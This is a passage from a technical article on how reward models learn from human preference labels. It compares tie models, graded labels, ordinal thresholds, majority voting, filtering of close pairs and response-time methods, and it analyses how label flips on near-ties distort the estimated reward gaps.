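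RSPO's apparent lead over DPO is hard to attribute to a better treatment of the link. All predicted gaps are zero at the start of training, so RSPO's gradient initially points in exactly the same direction as DPO's, and each run made only 25 updates from there. With more data and longer training, the two methods should approach similarly distorted gaps. Neither experiment used human labels, so it is still unknown whether real raters' curves are far enough from logistic to justify the added complexity.

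### The price of a free curve

PSPO's staircase is flat between its steps, so a small change in the predicted gaps usually leaves the likelihood unchanged and gives training no gradient to follow. For the language model, Kallus smoothed the steps and mixed in 5 per cent of a logistic curve. OSPO needed the same mixture for the language model, as well as limits on how close its estimated shares could come to 0 or 1. In the synthetic test, both methods started from a short DPO run. A developer using either method would have to tune more settings than with DPO, without clean labels to tune them on.

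The guarantees also weaken quickly as reward models become more flexible. For one class of moderately complex models, Kallus's bound on OSPO's error falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, and his bound on RSPO's error falls with the twelfth root. Halving OSPO's bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, and halving RSPO's takes 4,096 times as many. Actual errors may fall faster than these upper bounds, but the bounds give little reason to expect that leaving the link function unspecified requires no extra data.

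A network large enough to memorize its training labels can score every chosen response above the rejected one, which yields a perfect AUC and a staircase that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step. The estimated curve then reflects memorization instead of the raters. Fitting the curve on comparisons the network has not trained on would reduce this problem.

As future work, Kallus suggests a procedure that takes less computation. It would fit the rewards once, estimate the curve from the predicted gaps, and refit the rewards with that curve held fixed. This resembles ordinary training and would be easy to try, but errors in the first fit can persist. For A, B and C, a rising curve can match the three recorded shares exactly using the distorted Bradley–Terry rewards, so the second fit leaves those rewards unchanged. The requirement that gaps add up can reveal such errors only when there are many overlapping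 comparisons.

If the model cannot represent the best policy, the three learners may converge to different policies even with unlimited data, because each finds the closest policy by its own measure. A misspecified Bradley–Terry model converges to its limiting fit in much the same way. Kallus leaves the size of the resulting error to later work.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that one curve fits all raters and prompts. Differences in rater skill are harmless if all raters share the same rewards and the developer assigns comparisons at random. Suppose half the raters have skill b = 2 and half have b = 0.5. Together they choose the better response 75 per cent of the time at a reward gap of 1 and 86 per cent at a gap of 2. The average of two rising curves also rises, so each choice rate still corresponds to one reward gap.

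Fitting a single curve stops working if the developer sends different prompts to different raters. Suppose the skilled raters judge code and the others judge essays. The better of two programs might get 88 per cent of the votes when the reward gap is 1, while the better of two essays gets only 73 per cent when the gap is 2. A single curve would then make the smaller gap look larger. Separate curves for code and essays would restore the order within each group, but each would have its own scale, so the developer couldn't compare a gap between programs with one between essays. Having the same randomly chosen raters judge some of both would make that comparison possible, as long as those raters find code and essays equally hard to judge.

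## Ties, graded preferences, repeated labels and response times

When labels only name the better response, developers can't tell whether a 58 per cent share comes from a small gap or from a larger gap with flips. They can collect more information by letting raters declare a tie or grade the strength of a preference, asking several people about the same pair, or recording how long each choice takes. Most of this information makes labels on close comparisons more precise, but little of it helps distinguish flips from small gaps.

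### Ties as a third answer

Two extensions of Bradley–Terry treat a tie as a third outcome. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater perceives the gap with some noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. The first response wins with probability

1 / [1 + θ·exp(−d)],

the second wins with probability 1 / [1 + θ·exp(d)], and the probability of a tie is

(θ² − 1) / {[1 + θ·exp(−d)]·[1 + θ·exp(d)]}.

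The number θ is 1 if raters never declare ties, and it rises with the threshold. In Davidson's model of 1970, the first response wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−d) + 2ν·exp(−d/2)],

and the probability of a tie is 2ν·exp(−d/2) times as large. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay at exp(d), as they are under Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property. With θ at 3 or ν at 1, raters call half of all exactly equal pairs ties.

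Most comparison datasets have no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model but have to name a winner, and choose at random when they see a tie. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry gap is

d + log{[2θ + (1 + θ²)·exp(−d)] / [1 + θ² + 2θ·exp(−d)]}.

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 when θ is 3.

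Forcing raters to choose therefore creates errors on near-ties. The resulting curve is the average of two logistic curves shifted by log θ in opposite directions, a form that Kallus used to test methods with an unknown link. When θ is 3, it matches Bradley–Terry choices with a flip rate of 12.5 per cent at a gap of 0, 6 per cent at a gap of 2 and 1 per cent at a gap of 4. For the flip rate at a gap of 0 to reach the 30 per cent in the working example, raters would have to see 77 per cent of exactly equal pairs as ties.

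If raters can declare ties, a developer who still wants to fit Bradley–Terry may drop the ties or count each one as half a win for each response. Counting half-wins gives the same expected loss as breaking ties at random. The table shows the fitted gaps for a single pair with θ = 3 and ν = 1.

| True gap | Rao–Kupper: ties (%) | Ties split | Ties dropped | Davidson: ties (%) | Ties split | Ties dropped |
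|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 49 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 39 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 21 | 2 | 4 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties is harmless and splitting them changes only the scale. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties makes small gaps about 50 per cent too large. The right treatment of ties depends on how raters use the tie option, which a developer would have to learn from the data.

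Recording ties also makes labels more informative. If raters label half of all equal pairs as ties, a label with a tie option carries twice as much information about a very small gap as a forced choice. But a rater may declare a tie after missing a large difference, like the hidden bug in the earlier example, and a tie model then pulls its estimate of that large gap towards zero.

### Experiments with simulated ties

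Liu, Ge and Zhu first drew labels from a known reward and broke the ties at random to train a Bradley–Terry model. A model trained with the ties intact came closer to the true reward gaps, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They don't report the size of either model's error.

They also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, it calculates the true gap that would produce the network's current predicted gap, and puts that larger gap into the ordinary loss. This seems to work in the wrong direction, because training then matches the enlarged gap to the recorded share, which makes the network's own output smaller. With θ at 3 and a true gap of 1, an ordinary fit gives 0.77 and the corrected one gives 0.58. The loss should instead convert the network's output into the smaller gap that forced choices would show.

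The correction nevertheless raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53 to 60 per cent for a model with 160 million parameters. A larger model trained with it won 54 to 56 per cent of the comparisons against DPO that weren't ties. These gains are unlikely to come from more accurate gap sizes.

In their last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF. One found 847 and the other 3,553 among more than 160,000 pairs, so the researchers trained on smaller sets with a higher share of ties. The tie model's advantage over DPO grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie. The researchers set θ to 5, which implies that raters call a pair of equally good responses a tie two thirds of the time, far more often than these AI raters probably did.

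Chen and colleagues used ties in translation and summarization. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used the gaps predicted by a DPO model to decide which pairs were ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, lowered performance at almost every distance from the starting model. The two versions of DPO with a tie model avoided this loss, performing about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the starting model. On a held-out set of translation pairs, half of them tied, DPO trained on clear pairs alone correctly classified 60 per cent as a win or a tie under Rao and Kupper's rule. DPO trained on both clear and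 tied pairs reached 67 per cent, and the Rao–Kupper version reached 73 per cent.

Neither study used ties that people had declared, although MultiPref contains some. Equal metric scores for two translations are also weak evidence about whether a person would call them tied, or how often that person would flip the label if forced to choose.

### Margins and soft labels from grades

Strength ratings put comparisons in a rough order of closeness, as the Llama 2 accuracy figures showed, and developers can use them in training in several ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin m from the predicted reward gap g, so that the loss became −log σ(g − m). In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2's developers multiplied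 the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, according to the rating. A third method replaces the label with a probability that depends on the rating, such as 95, 85, 75 or 65 per cent.

To see what margins and soft labels do to the gaps, suppose raters always choose the grade that fits the size of the gap, even when they pick the worse response. With the near-tie errors of the working example, unlimited labels on a single pair give these fits:

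| True gap | Grade | No grades | Margin loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Negligibly better | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Better | 1.73 | 3.54 | 1.07 |
| 4 | Significantly better | 3.74 | 6.71 | 2.57 |

The gap of 2 should be four times the gap of 0.5. It is 5.5 times as large without grades and more than 11 times as large with either the margin loss or soft labels. The margin loss widens the large gaps without changing the small one, while soft labels further shrink the small gap, which flipped labels have already reduced. Multiplying the loss doesn't change the fit to any single pair, but it gives close pairs less influence when the gaps conflict.

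When grades are unreliable, the margin loss gives inconsistent results on close pairs. If raters grade the gap of 0.5 as "better", the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the fitted gap rises from 0.31 to 1.15, even though the share of votes is the same.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues estimate the strength of each preference from models instead of raters. They average the gap predicted by their ten reward models and convert it to a soft label with the logistic curve. A pair with an average near zero gets a label near 50 per cent, and a negative average gives a label that favours the rejected response. This limits memorization of individual labels, but all ten models learn from the same flipped labels. If the models estimate a true gap of 0.5 as 0.31, the soft label is 58 per cent, and a new model trained on it will also learn a gap of 0.31.

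Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, say that soft labels are correct if the average numerical label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. Under this condition, graded and binary labels give the same expected loss, but graded labels vary less, so a model has less noise to fit.

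The condition fails when raters flip their grades. If a rater gives the opposite grade with probability e, the average label's distance from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − 2e, just as with binary labels. Grades therefore reduce the variance on a near tie but do not remove the bias.

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the idea with simulated grades that met the condition exactly, using a large reward model's scores as the truth. A one-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.7 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained on binary labels, 80.2 with three grades, 81.0 with five and 81.9 with the exact probabilities. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.8 per cent.

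In a second experiment, they kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Making half the pairs ties reduced the two-billion-parameter model's log loss against the true probabilities from 6.48 without ties to 0.58. A model that always predicted 50 per cent would score 0.69, so the model trained without ties had learned reward gaps that were far too wide. Ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy, and training on only ties failed.

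### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid fixed margins by using ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing. Their model assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap between two responses with logistic noise, and a set of thresholds divides the perceived gaps into grades. The probability of grade k or lower is σ(ζ − g), where ζ is the upper threshold for grade k and g is the first response's predicted reward minus the second's. They fit the thresholds and rewards together. Rao and Kupper's tie model is the special case with two thresholds, one on each side of zero.

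Liu, Pan and colleagues object that a tie model with more grades needs too many extra settings. This is less of a problem if training can learn the thresholds, but a developer must still limit their scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training pair in the right grade, widening all reward gaps and thresholds always lowers the loss, so they add a penalty on large thresholds.

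The thresholds help detect flips on easy pairs more than on close ones. Suppose the outermost thresholds are at −3 and 3, and the true gap is 3. The model then predicts that half the ratings will be "much better" and only 0.25 per cent "much worse". A flip rate of 2 per cent adds another percentage point to "much worse", far more than ordinary noise would explain. But if a rater turns "slightly better" into "slightly worse" on a near tie, the result looks like ordinary uncertainty. With the working example's errors, even very fine grades would give a fitted gap of about 0.32 for a true gap of 0.5, compared with 0.31 from binary labels.

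On the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 ratings, the version with symmetric thresholds had the highest overall score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. It also predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 48.7 per cent for thresholds fitted afterwards to the gaps of other reward models.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked a benchmark pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference could be due to scale, because the penalty on thresholds limits the size of all score gaps and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

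Their tests with corrupted grades leave out near-tie errors. In one test, they moved grades up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference but never reverses it. Even with every grade moved, the RewardBench score was 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 for the original grades. In the other, they replaced grades at random, regardless of the gap between the two responses. The score fell to 80.4 per cent with a quarter of the grades replaced and 75.7 with half.

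### Comparing one preference with another

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether A beats B by more than C beats D. The method uses the model's current predicted gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. It limits this margin to a range that starts at zero, and the weaker pair does not itself update the model.

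Near ties therefore have little influence if the developer matches preferences at random. The weakest tenth of preferences supplies 1 per cent of the stronger sides, while the strongest tenth supplies 19 per cent. A wrong label on the weaker side also does little harm, because a negative predicted gap becomes a margin of zero, but one on the stronger side still teaches the model the wrong order.

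The paper trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using score differences to decide which preferences were stronger. Random matching beat plain DPO in 62.4 per cent of comparisons judged by a larger reward model. A version of DPO that used the score differences directly as margins won 61.3 per cent. When GPT-4.1 compared the strengths for a sample of 5,000 preferences, random matching won 62.2 per cent and the margin version 56.9 per cent.

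The paper's test with margin-dependent errors, described earlier, did not change the original choices between responses. Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 increased accuracy with random matching from 67.2 to 69.5 per cent, and the win rate from 56 to 59 per cent. The paper interprets this as robustness to annotation noise.

But at a temperature of 16, two preferences that differ in strength by 2 points get the right label only 53 per cent of the time. If almost random judgments work as well as accurate ones, this test gives little evidence that the judgments matter. In another test, flipping half of the judgments at random did lower the win rate. Neither test shows what happens when raters choose the wrong response on a near tie.

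### Several raters on the same pair

If three raters each err independently with probability q, a majority vote is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³.

A majority vote reduces a 30 per cent error rate to 21.6 per cent with three raters and 16.3 per cent with five. Voting helps less on close pairs, where three raters reduce a 45 per cent error rate only to 42.5 per cent. It also helps less when raters share mistakes. If something sways all three raters to the same answer 36 per cent of the time, and they otherwise judge independently, the error rate falls from 30 to 24.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of raters miss the hidden bug, a vote of three raises the error rate to 64.8 per cent.

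Majority voting also changes the link function. If a share p of raters would choose the first response, that response wins a vote of three with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p follows Bradley–Terry with reward gap d, the vote no longer does, because its log-odds are about 1.5d for small gaps and about 2d − 1.1 for large ones, instead of d.

| True gap | One rater, near-tie error | Vote of three, no flips | Vote of three, near-tie error |
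|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.20 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 6.95 | 6.44 |

For a gap of 0.5, voting seems to repair the damage from flips, but only because flips shrink the gap and voting stretches it by nearly the same amount. Voting raises the ratio between the estimated gaps for 2 and 0.5 from 5.5 to 5.8, further from the true ratio of 4. Even without flips, the voted log-odds aren't additive. Gaps of 0.5 and 2 become 0.75 and 3.20, which sum to 3.95, while a direct comparison with a gap of 2.5 gives 4.09.

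Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue for voting. They prove that a reward model trained on majority labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other, it gets the highest reward, which ordinary training on separate votes doesn't guarantee. This suits best-of-n selection, but a win with 51 per cent of a large panel counts as much as a win with 99 per cent.

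Xiao and colleagues also prove that reward modelling has this property when each comparison has at most one label, as in most datasets. But their result concerns the majority of the recorded labels, and on a near tie a single label often differs from what most raters would have said.

A developer who keeps the vote shares, or enters every vote as a separate record, avoids the change in link function that majority voting causes. The shares still include the flips, so adding raters only makes the estimate of the distorted share more precise. But separate votes preserve information that a majority vote discards. For raters who follow Bradley–Terry, the majority label from three votes holds 75 per cent of the information in the separate votes at a very small gap, 37 per cent at a gap of 2 and only 7 per cent at a gap of 4.

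A reward model usually learns more from new pairs than from repeated votes on the same pairs, because new pairs cover more prompts and more kinds of difference. Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer a certain feature, and the true share of raters who prefer it varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average near one half. Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs give an estimate with 32 per cent more variance than one vote on each of 3,000 pairs. Repeated labels are still useful on a sample of pairs for measuring how often raters disagree.

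### Leaving out the closest pairs

Many developers avoid the problem by leaving out close pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, Llama 3's developers trained with DPO only on preferences graded "better" or "significantly better", and Qwen2's developers paired the responses that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. The argument for leaving out close pairs is that flips make their labels less informative and a network may memorize the wrong labels. In the working example, flips reduce the information in a label on a very close pair to about a sixth of normal.

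Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by estimated preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on tenths with strengths near zero were correct about half the time. The strongest tenth didn't produce the best model, because training on it alone led to overfitting.

The argument against dropping close pairs is that they contain information that easy pairs lack. If clarity varies mainly between responses that are otherwise equal, a developer who drops those pairs removes most of the evidence about clarity. Training on near ties also keeps a model from predicting large gaps between responses of similar quality. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on clear pairs only, its predicted gaps on new tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2. When they included tied pairs and used the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard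 deviation was 1.3.

Dropping close pairs adds bias when the model being trained decides which pairs are close. Suppose the true gap is 0.5, and memorizing a label moves the predicted gap by one unit towards that label. The model then predicts a gap of 1.5 if the label favours the better response and −0.5 if it favours the worse one. A rule that keeps only pairs whose predicted gap exceeds 1 in absolute value will keep every label for the better response and drop the rest. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the next fit greatly overestimates the gap.

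Scoring each pair with a model that hasn't trained on its label prevents this, because the prediction can't depend on the label. The rule must also ignore the sign of the gap, because dropping pairs where the model disagrees with the rater again removes mainly votes for the response the model scores lower. Even a sound rule will exclude important differences that the scoring model can't detect, and further training on the selected pairs won't reveal them.

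Recent experiments that change the weight of close pairs give mixed results. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, one sampling method represented every preference equally, and so included more weak preferences than random matching did. It had higher accuracy on held-out labels than random matching (80.0 against 71.1 per cent) but a lower win rate (57.8 against 62.4 per cent). It classified weak preferences better and strong ones worse. Multiplying the DPO loss by the score difference, which gives close pairs less weight, produced a win rate of only 53.7 per cent against plain DPO.

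Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a loss that gives weak preferences less weight. It had the highest overall score in 2 of their 12 combinations, while their own method, which uses all the grades, had the highest in 7. None of these studies varied only the cutoff for close pairs on human labels, so they don't show where a developer should set that cutoff.

### Slow choices and small gaps

People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each response. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the average rate of accumulation, called the drift, equal to the reward gap d and places the boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2. The rater then chooses the first response with the Bradley–Terry probability, and the average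 decision time is

tanh(d/2) / (2d),

which approaches 1/4 as the gap approaches zero. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same kind of model and notes that it reduces to Bradley–Terry if one ignores the times.

Combining choices with response times lets a developer estimate the gap without the logistic curve, which levels off on easy comparisons. If a choice of the first response counts as 1/2 and a choice of the second as −1/2, the average choice divided by the average response time equals d exactly. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds estimators around this ratio. For the drift-diffusion model, they converge at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The paper's methods also apply to other models of how people decide.

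Suppose raters reach a decision normally but sometimes record the wrong response. The time stays the same, and flips multiply the ratio by 1 − 2e:

| True gap | Average time, relative to an exact tie (%) | Ratio of choice to time, near-tie error | Bradley–Terry fit, near-tie error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 92 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 76 | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 48 | 3.96 | 3.74 |

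The ratio is nearly correct for large gaps but hardly better than Bradley–Terry for small ones. In principle, response times could separate flips from small gaps, which labels without times can't do. If raters take 92 per cent as long as they would on an exact tie, the gap is 1, so a 68 per cent share implies a flip rate of 11 per cent.

Response times are least useful on near ties, because the average time barely changes with the size of the gap there. A gap of 0.5 shortens the average decision by only 2 per cent compared with an exact tie. Even a developer who knows how long an exact tie takes would need about 13,000 timed decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. About 130 preference labels would be enough if none were flipped.

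Response times can be more useful when raters have different preferences. If half of them prefer the first response by a gap of 4 and half prefer the second by as much, the votes split evenly, as they would if every rater were indifferent, but each rater decides about twice as fast as an indifferent one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of such a group without records of which rater gave which label.

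The simple ratio isn't enough for this purpose because it gives slow raters too much weight. If half the raters have a gap of 4 and half are indifferent, the ratio is 1.3, but the average gap is 2. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* avoids this problem by assuming that several annotators share the same reward. It proves that a model can't use examples in its prompt to adapt to new groups for every reward if those examples have only binary labels, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

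*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times in bandit problems, where an algorithm learns by choosing which options to present. In its review of earlier work, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times have improved both bandit performance and predictions of new choices. Response times are harder to model when raters compare two long answers, because raters may spend most of the recorded time reading.

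*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that an extended drift-diffusion model includes the time people need to process the alternatives. Ignoring that time can distort estimates more than near-tie errors do. If reading takes as long as deciding between exactly tied alternatives, the ratio of choice to response time gives 0.25 and 1.30 for true gaps of 0.5 and 4, even when no labels are flipped. Raters who click without reading also appear to have strong preferences, and those who overlook a bug and hesitate over formatting appear to face a near tie.
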